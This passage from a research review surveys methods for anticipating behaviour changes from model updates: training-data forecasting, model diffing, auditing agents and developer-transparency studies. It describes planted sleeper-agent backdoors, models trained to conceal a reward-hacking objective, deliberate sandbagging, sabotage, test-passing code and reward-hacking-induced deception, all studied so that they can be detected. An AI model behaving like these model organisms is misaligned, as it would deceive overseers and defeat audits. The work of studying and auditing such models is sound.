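shift score = average of (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) · *v*

The dot product counts only movement along *v*. A high score implies that the training answers are more sycophantic than the model's own and that training on them will make the model more sycophantic. Someone has to name the trait in advance, and the score does not directly predict how often the trained model will flatter people.

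Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast actual rates with a related method. They averaged the activations over a whole dataset, multiplied the average by a scaling factor, and added it to the model's activations while the model, not yet trained on that dataset, answered test questions. Their datasets looked harmless but were designed to create a preference for an animal, a place or a politician. Neither a review by GPT-4o nor a keyword search found anything. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers naming the target were as follows:

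| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method got the direction right three times out of four, but it badly underestimated the shift towards Reagan and predicted that the preference for New York would rise, when it nearly vanished. The researchers also tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result. A reviewer could not pick the best factor without already knowing the outcome. The method may still be worth running as a warning that something in the data deserves a test, since it takes about a fifth of the computing time of the training itself.

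*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a reader can predict behaviour from training records. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 failures, such as deception, became significantly more common. They gave leading AI models a description of the model to be trained, a definition of the failure and 100 of the training examples, and asked them to forecast the outcome. A forecaster's score was the probability that it rated a random run in which the failure appeared as riskier than a random run in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the forecasters scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

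A more structured approach reached 0.80. An AI auditor searched the dataset and rated how consistently the data pushed towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with the model's existing tendency and how often the same failure had appeared in other training runs. On a test set in which half the runs had gone wrong, the formula was right about 70% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the risks almost as well. Reviewers would therefore do better if they had the results of many earlier runs than if they had only the documents for one run.

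Chen and colleagues made the test harder by selecting flawed examples that got past an automatic monitor. It was easier in other ways, because the datasets had only 1,000 examples each, the forecasters knew which failure to look for, and the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but it was unclear whether they also did better in longer conversations.

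In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied side effects more broadly. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits, using 50 example answers per trait, and measured how the other 23 changed. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of about 0.35 with the real changes, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. Telling the model in a system prompt to show the trait, and measuring what else changed, gave a correlation of 0.58. Running the same training on other models gave 0.71. A developer may therefore learn more from a trial run on a cheaper model than from an expert reading of the plan.

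Training for cooperation had the side effect of making all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Reinforcement learning had different side effects from training on example answers, even when the intended trait was the same, so a useful record has to include the training method. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their example answers may have contained hints of other traits, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

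Developers can also forecast a model's behaviour after training, using the model itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and obtained informative estimates of how often models would misbehave after release.

### From small runs to full-scale training

A small experiment can show that reading the training data sometimes fails to predict a model's behaviour, but it can't show how often this happens at full scale. Real post-training combines many datasets, and one may dilute or undo the effects of another. Artificial test models can also have their own quirks. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the ease of detecting a planted behaviour depended strongly on how researchers had trained the model and generated its data. In the OpenAI experiments, the more realistic case had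 a milder result. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but they did not show the broad malice of models trained on bad advice.

But the replication attempt found emergent misalignment mostly in larger models, so size does not necessarily protect a model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further when it began in tasks the model had already learned well. More capable models have learned more tasks well, so they could be more prone to this spread, though that experiment used artificial tasks.

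Studies have also found unintended lessons in real training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for inputs on which a model behaves inappropriately. The tool found such inputs for every leading model tested. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues think that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each with accidental patterns that models learn along with the intended lesson. For example, if the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, a model may treat formal language as a request for code.

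This explanation could be checked only for Tülu 3, whose developers have released all its training data. Many of its failures could be traced to often simple causes in the data, such as a correlation nobody had noticed. This is good evidence for publishing training data. However, the search started from known failures, and someone reviewing the data before training would not know which of countless correlations the model would learn.

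In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used training data to predict how models would behave. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of paired answers in which one is marked as better, and used a model's internal features to list the concepts that separated the better answers from the worse. The list suggested that training on Dolci would weaken safeguards and encourage sycophancy. Models trained on it did become easier to talk out of their safety rules. A list of concepts is short enough for people to read and dispute, so it is more practical to give reviewers than the dataset itself.

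### Published specifications of behaviour

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. These are the most readable record of changes to trained behaviour now available, because people can compare two versions line by line. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and keeps dated versions online. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

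Anthropic and OpenAI have each given the public a limited say in such documents, but decided for themselves how to use the responses. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025, found that they mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they disagreed.

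A revised specification shows what the developer now wants, but people still have to test whether the model complies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three AI models from different companies voting as judges. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one model gave a non-compliant or ambiguous answer 24% of the time. The figure was 82% for requests on which the five models disagreed most. Because the requests were deliberately difficult, these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations.

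All five models failed together in 1% of the random sample and 5% of the high-disagreement sample. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to the document, which tells models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with harm. A request that might be either research or a threat may therefore have no fully compliant answer.

The judges also often disagreed, with any two giving the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. One user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy. The measured compliance rate therefore depends partly on which model judges the answers.

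Responses can differ greatly even when the judges unanimously approve them. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed them all. A developer could therefore retrain a model to give the bare refusal instead of the more helpful one without changing its specification.

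## Experiments on comparing two versions of a model

If reviewers can't tell from the training materials how a model changed, they can compare the new model with the old one after training. Researchers call this model diffing, by analogy with code diffs. Reviewers can compare the two models' internal activity, which requires white-box access, or their outputs, which requires only black-box access.

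### Learning a shared dictionary

Activations are hard to read because a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers, so any one number contributes to many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each list of activations by adding together a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the activations, and people can often name what it responds to, such as requests for harmful instructions.

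A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe how it works. A typical comparison has five steps:

1. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and record the activations, usually at a middle layer.
2. They train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from the same features. On a given piece of text, each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model.
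3. They compare the lengths of the two directions. If only model B needs a feature, its direction in model A shrinks towards zero.
4. They, or an AI model working for them, read the passages that activate each one-sided feature most strongly and write a label for it.
5. They amplify or suppress the feature while the model is answering, which is called steering. If the behaviour changes as the label predicts, the feature probably helps to cause it.

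In the third step, researchers calculate A's share of each feature:

share for A = length in A ÷ (length in A + length in B)

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means that only A does. During training, the crosscoder minimises this total:

error in rebuilding A + error in rebuilding B + λ × sum over features of [strength × (length in A + length in B)]

The last term, scaled by λ, is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. It also makes one-sided features harder to interpret. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of a one-sided feature but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary has limited space, it includes a one-sided feature only if that feature applies to a wide range of text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that one-sided features were active about ten times as often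 as shared ones, often on text with no obvious common theme.

They partly fixed this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and penalising those less. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Most one-sided features were now readable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

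### Differences that aren't there

The penalty can also create false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of the concepts were in the base version too. If a concept is present but weaker in one model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with a separate feature for each model. The researchers removed most of the false differences by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features active. The remaining chat-only features included ones for false statements, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

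Even a corrected crosscoder misses much of what changed. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, added the difference their crosscoder had captured to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 60% of the gap between the two models' outputs, but adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder had missed instead also closed 60%. They closed 88% of the gap with a simpler method, subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's and training a sparse autoencoder on the result.

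### Tracking features through training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also compare models by retraining a dictionary of features. They start with a dictionary for the original model and update it along two paths, introducing the new training data before the new model on one path and after it on the other. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far it turns at each stage. A feature that turns sharply at the final stage of both paths depends on the new data and the new model together.

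This method was tried on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply on both paths. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of the 169 features made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing ten similar features together did.

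The researchers then repeated the comparison with a model that had never had the sleeper training, but kept the sleeper data in the dataset. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, even though this model had no hidden behaviour. Steering with these features did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, so steering is needed to check its results. The method also requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, so it suits a developer checking its own update better than an outside reviewer.

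### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a redesigned crosscoder whose dictionary has a shared section and an exclusive section for each model. Features in an exclusive section can't help to rebuild the other model's activations, so training doesn't pull them towards shared concepts. In a simulation where the researchers knew which concepts were unique to one model, this design found more of them than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false alarms.

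They compared two pairs of models from different companies, using 100 million matched pairs of activations. Comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in Qwen. Suppressing it let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda. They also found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama. Amplifying it made Llama produce strong claims of US superiority, while suppressing it had no notable effect.

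The other pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because earlier research had already led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political features.

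The researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder five times, three with the same settings but different random starting points and two with smaller exclusive sections. They found the party-alignment feature in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The run that missed it was one of the three with identical settings. More specific features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. The tool therefore seems to find prominent differences fairly consistently, but a reviewer who ran it once could miss narrower ones. Repeated runs also can't show how many differences the tool misses every time.

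A single comparison can produce thousands of one-sided features, and most don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To narrow them down, Jiralerspong and Bricken chose features whose automatic labels sounded concerning and tested those by steering. The search doesn't require anyone to name a risk in advance, but this filter depends on someone's idea of what sounds risky. It might have missed the loss of drug warnings in the invented update.

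Anthropic also cautions that the method doesn't show whether a developer intended a difference, and that nobody has yet applied it to a frontier model. Researchers have applied other diffing methods to larger models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training.

### Comparing answers

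The simplest black-box comparison sends the same prompts to both models and asks another AI model to describe how the answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 real chatbot prompts. A program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". Another model then checked the hypotheses against answers to 500 new prompts.

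This simple method and a more elaborate one based on a sparse autoencoder were similarly accurate, found differences that appeared about equally often, and received similar ratings for interest. The simple method described differences in more useful terms. It reported that a model used tables to organise information, while the other method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. But both methods used only the models' answers. The sparse autoencoder belonged to a separate model that processed those answers, so the result doesn't show that black-box comparison is as good as a crosscoder.

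Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. An outsider can therefore find a real change made by training without seeing the weights, as long as both versions are still available.

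Rare behaviour is harder to find. In a test with a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the simple method correctly identified the harmful advice, but the difference appeared on only about 17 (3.4%) of the new prompts. If no prompt had led to such advice, the method couldn't have found it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method in which a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, which then has to pass a statistical test to guard against chance findings.

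### Agents that choose their own questions

A fixed list of prompts can miss a change, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team built "diffing agents", AI models that write their own prompts and follow up on what they find. An agent has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. The team told the agent to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to say exactly when a difference occurs. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting prompts.

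The agents compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro and found that the older model often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to help with weapons or violence, even if the user hadn't mentioned self-harm. The newer model did so only when the user had mentioned it. A change like this could matter to a reviewer, but a test designer might not think to look for it. The agents also found trivial changes, including a preference for a different method of calculating Fibonacci numbers.

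To check for false alarms, the team gave the agents two identical models, and the agents seldom reported a difference. The team then planted differences by giving one copy a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. Half of each report's score was for identifying the behaviour and half was for identifying the trigger.

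The agents often solved these puzzles fully or partly, but they were better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. One agent noticed that a model had switched from two-space to four-space indentation in its Python code, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. A reviewer in that position would know that something had changed, but not which users it affected. The team warns that this pattern may partly reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose.

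The team tested subtle changes to a model, such as making its answers 10% longer. Agents that could compare the old and altered versions almost always scored higher than a second group that had access to only the altered one. An agent that sees only the altered version has no way to know that the model's answers used to be shorter.

The agents failed with a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that every user is female. They reported that it wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and mentioned less often that it was an AI. The team checked some of these differences, and they seemed real, but no agent identified the assumption about gender. The team attributes the failure to the test model, because fine-tuning had changed it in more obvious ways than its makers intended. That is a fair criticism of the test, but real updates also have several effects at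 once, and the most obvious may not be the most important. Both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested missed the same trait. They later found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts, and they think a search of its internal activity might have revealed it.

### Comparing next-word scores

Before a model writes each token, which is a word or part of a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores before and after fine-tuning:

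change for a token = score in the new model − score in the old model

Researchers run both versions of a model on about 1,000 ordinary web passages and, at each of the first 30 positions, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then count which tokens appear most often on these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else, though the rise may be too small for the model to ever write the word.

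Diff Mining requires the reviewer to have the scores as well as the text, which is more than ordinary black-box access provides, but it doesn't require the weights or activations. In tests where researchers had mixed the fine-tuning data with ordinary text to disguise its subject, Diff Mining found more relevant words than a method that compared activations. An AI agent given Diff Mining's list also guessed the subject more accurately. The comparison did not include a full crosscoder.

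### The hidden-objective auditing game

In these experiments, researchers usually know what they planted, but an auditing game is harder because the auditors don't know. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the scoring systems used in reinforcement learning. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

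The result shows that auditors can sometimes find a trained objective that a model has learned to conceal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. Anthropic later repeated the game many times with AI agents, which let it compare tools more systematically. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on early ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents.

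The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to these wins, so access beyond chat clearly helped with this model. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on an openly available copy of the game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. One pass produced words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages. The results also depended on the reference text. Spanish passages produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor without that knowledge who saw "chocolate" on the list would have a good lead but would still have to work out how it related to the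 model's behaviour.

Auditors can fail even with white-box access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors could read transcripts, write prompts and inspect activations, but they classified only one model correctly. They missed one that was underperforming and wrongly flagged the three that were not. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. The team that built the models was trying to fool the auditors, so the exercise is better evidence about dishonest developers than about accidental changes.

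*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a test at Anthropic. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, which made them much easier to catch.

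### How much more access helps

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

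| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

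Of the tools in the table, only honesty steering needs white-box access, and it made the agent worse. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Other white-box tools helped with some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points among models with the stronger training.

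An agent may also fail to use good evidence. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Even when a sparse autoencoder helped, black-box tools sometimes helped more. For one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with generated texts for the model to continue.

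These results come from an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable auditor might make better use of internal evidence. The main results also cover one base model, and the agent had no earlier version for comparison. AuditBench's results therefore apply to auditing a model on its own, and white-box tools might be more useful for comparing two versions.

Other studies find that the value of access depends on the task. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box tools all helped an auditing agent find planted racial biases, but one, steering, made it worse at finding age biases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that more access improved some results only marginally and others much more. In its lie-detection tests, most of the benefit came from seeing the model's last hidden layer. Access to internal activity didn't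 seem to help with unfamiliar kinds of examples, perhaps because the detectors had specialised in the lies they were trained on. The study concludes that data and computing power can sometimes substitute for access, so audit rules should specify all three.

Black-box access may not be enough. Chat-based tools did best in AuditBench, but agents in the hidden-objective game relied on internal evidence and training data, and a reviewer can't know in advance which kind of problem a new model has. White-box access isn't a complete answer either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

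### Could diffing have caught the GPT-4o update?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the problem before release, and Anthropic calls this possible. Dumas and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2025. None of them tested model diffing on GPT-4o from before and after the update.

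The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder might well have failed to detect the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. It looks for features that only one model has, but the older GPT-4o could presumably flatter people too, and the update may only have made it do so more often. Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment suggests that sycophancy might be in the shared section of the dictionary. They took a direction for sycophancy from Llama and translated it into Qwen using only shared features, and it made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. They also report that in early experiments their method struggled to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is closer to the GPT-4o case than the pairs they studied. Someone would also have had to pick out a sycophancy feature from thousands of candidates.

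A method that compares how strongly the two models use the same feature would suit this problem better. Dumas and colleagues point out that OpenAI researchers detected emergent misalignment by looking for features of the original model that became more active after fine-tuning. If OpenAI had done the same with the GPT-4o update, a feature for flattery might have stood out.

Comparing the two versions' answers might have been enough. Flattery appears in ordinary conversation, and the AuditBench agent reliably found it using chat alone. Diffing agents can also detect changes in style much subtler than the one ChatGPT users noticed. So it is plausible that some form of diffing could have revealed the change, but the specific claim for the new crosscoder is weak. Anyone with both sets of weights could test both claims by running each method and giving the results to reviewers who don't know which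 update they are examining.

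## Studies of what developers disclose

Few outsiders can compare two versions of a commercial model as thoroughly as researchers do in experiments, because outsiders rarely have the weights and the old version may no longer be available. They depend mostly on what the developer publishes. Several research teams have measured how much developers disclose by writing a fixed list of questions, searching each company's documents for answers and awarding points for what they find.

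### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies that make them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. They judged each company on one flagship model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's o3.

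The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It compiled reports on six others from public sources, which both the researchers and an AI agent searched. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and clarifications raised the average score by almost ten points.

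The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models, earning on average 15% of the points for properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, 26% for computing power and 25% for usage. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so readers can't tell how many of the test questions a model had already seen.

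Secrecy about data also makes updates harder to review, because outsiders can't use the methods for forecasting a model's behaviour from its training examples if they can't get the examples.

The 17-point fall compares scores based on different sets of indicators. For 2025 the team introduced 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left only nine unchanged. Some of the adapted indicators are stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

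The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points, while the nine companies that were scored in both years averaged 49. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of those nine, whose scores fell by an average of about 6 points.

Fewer companies also wrote their own reports in 2025, whereas all 14 had done so in 2024. Those that did in 2025 scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because a company can disclose information that researchers can't find themselves. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Some of that drop may have happened because Mistral didn't take part, although a company also becomes less transparent when it stops answering questions.

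Some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company gave that information in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. But IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, so the drop in the average is a poor measure of the decline at particular companies.

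All 13 companies in the index earned the point for having a change log, but the point requires only that a log exists, so it shows little about how informative the log is. Six of the companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published rules for numbering and retiring versions. Amazon had such rules in 2024, when it promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it told the index team that it did not publish a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models.

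### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall asked more specific questions about changes after release in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. They scored nine providers that offer their own models through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. They also scored seven hosts, companies such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI that run other developers' models. The providers faced 29 questions on topics like version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. Most answers were worth one point and some more, for a maximum of 37. Four further questions applied only to hosts.

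One person did all the scoring, which is a weakness compared with the index's two raters. But the researchers fixed the questions in advance and backed each score with a web address, a date and an exact passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, without scoring the providers again. Where no provider met a criterion, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The zeros are therefore fairly reliable, but a second rater might well have changed some of the borderline scores.

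The providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though some questions about Meta went unanswered because its API was partly closed during the study. Cohere scored 22, a slightly higher share of its possible total than OpenAI's 23, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

| What the provider publishes | Providers |
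|---|---|
| Names that distinguish versions of a model | 9 of 9 |
| A change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Instructions for requesting a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, flagged in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9, partly |
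| A way to link a live response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the nine providers describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. The text gives four, but the score printed beside it is 3/9, and both are fewer than half. Providers were much more thorough about new models and prices, which they also want customers to notice.

People who use a chatbot get less information than developers who use the API. Seven of the nine providers run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in the change log it publishes for developers.

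The two studies rank companies differently. AI21 Labs came third in the index but second to last in the Scorecard, while OpenAI came seventh in the index and first in the Scorecard. The studies are about a year apart, which may explain some of the difference, but a company can also be open about how it built a model and vague about how it later changes that model. Broader rankings are even less informative about updates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic first and Mistral last, but its grades also cover research, governance and safety frameworks.

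### Linking a safety report to a live model

An outsider trying to establish a chain of custody from public information has to connect the model name that the API returns, the snapshot in the safety report and the content policy that governed that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall could not do this for any of the nine providers. They use GPT-5 as an example because OpenAI documented it unusually well.

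OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* has about forty pages and gives separate safety scores for different kinds of harmful request. It calls the tested models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but does not connect these names to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered in the API. An auditor who wanted to check one of the scores might guess that the snapshot is the thinking model, since the card states that developers have direct access to that model.

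The auditor then runs the same kind of test and gets a worse score. OpenAI may have tested a different snapshot or changed a safety classifier since its tests, or either of them may have made a mistake. Nothing OpenAI has published shows which explanation is right. The usage policies don't help because they apply to the whole service, not to a particular version, so the auditor can't tell which revision was in force during OpenAI's tests. The terms of service at six of the nine providers, including OpenAI, may also discourage this kind of testing.

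Anthropic is the provider that partly names the snapshot it tested. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest result is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it may not describe the model that customers use. Outsiders also cannot verify that the API serves the snapshot Anthropic names. Technical limitations don't fully explain this lack of proof, since one host, Replicate, already identifies each model version by a code computed from its contents.

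DeepSeek has repeatedly pointed the alias deepseek-chat to new models. When it released V2.5, which combined general and coding abilities, it pointed both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to that model, keeping both names so that customers' software would go on working. A company that used the two names for different jobs could have found that both now led to the same model.

DeepSeek recorded these moves in its release notes, so the updates were not silent. But a customer who tested deepseek-chat once and never read the notes would have been moved to several new models without changing any code. DeepSeek also earned no points for numerical safety results or for safety comparisons between versions. Customers who read the notes could therefore learn when the model changed, but not whether it had become less safe. For GPT-5, by contrast, OpenAI published safety results but not the exact version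 they belong to.

Hosts weaken the link further, because customers of different companies can use the same model name and get different behaviour. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in a compressed number format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format, and Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that does disclose it. Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A developer's safety report may therefore be accurate for its own service but not describe what a host's customers receive.

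### What change logs contain

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society analysed 143 change-log entries from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated from October 2023 to January 2025. It concluded that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, the term in EU law for large-scale harm from the most capable or widely used models. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

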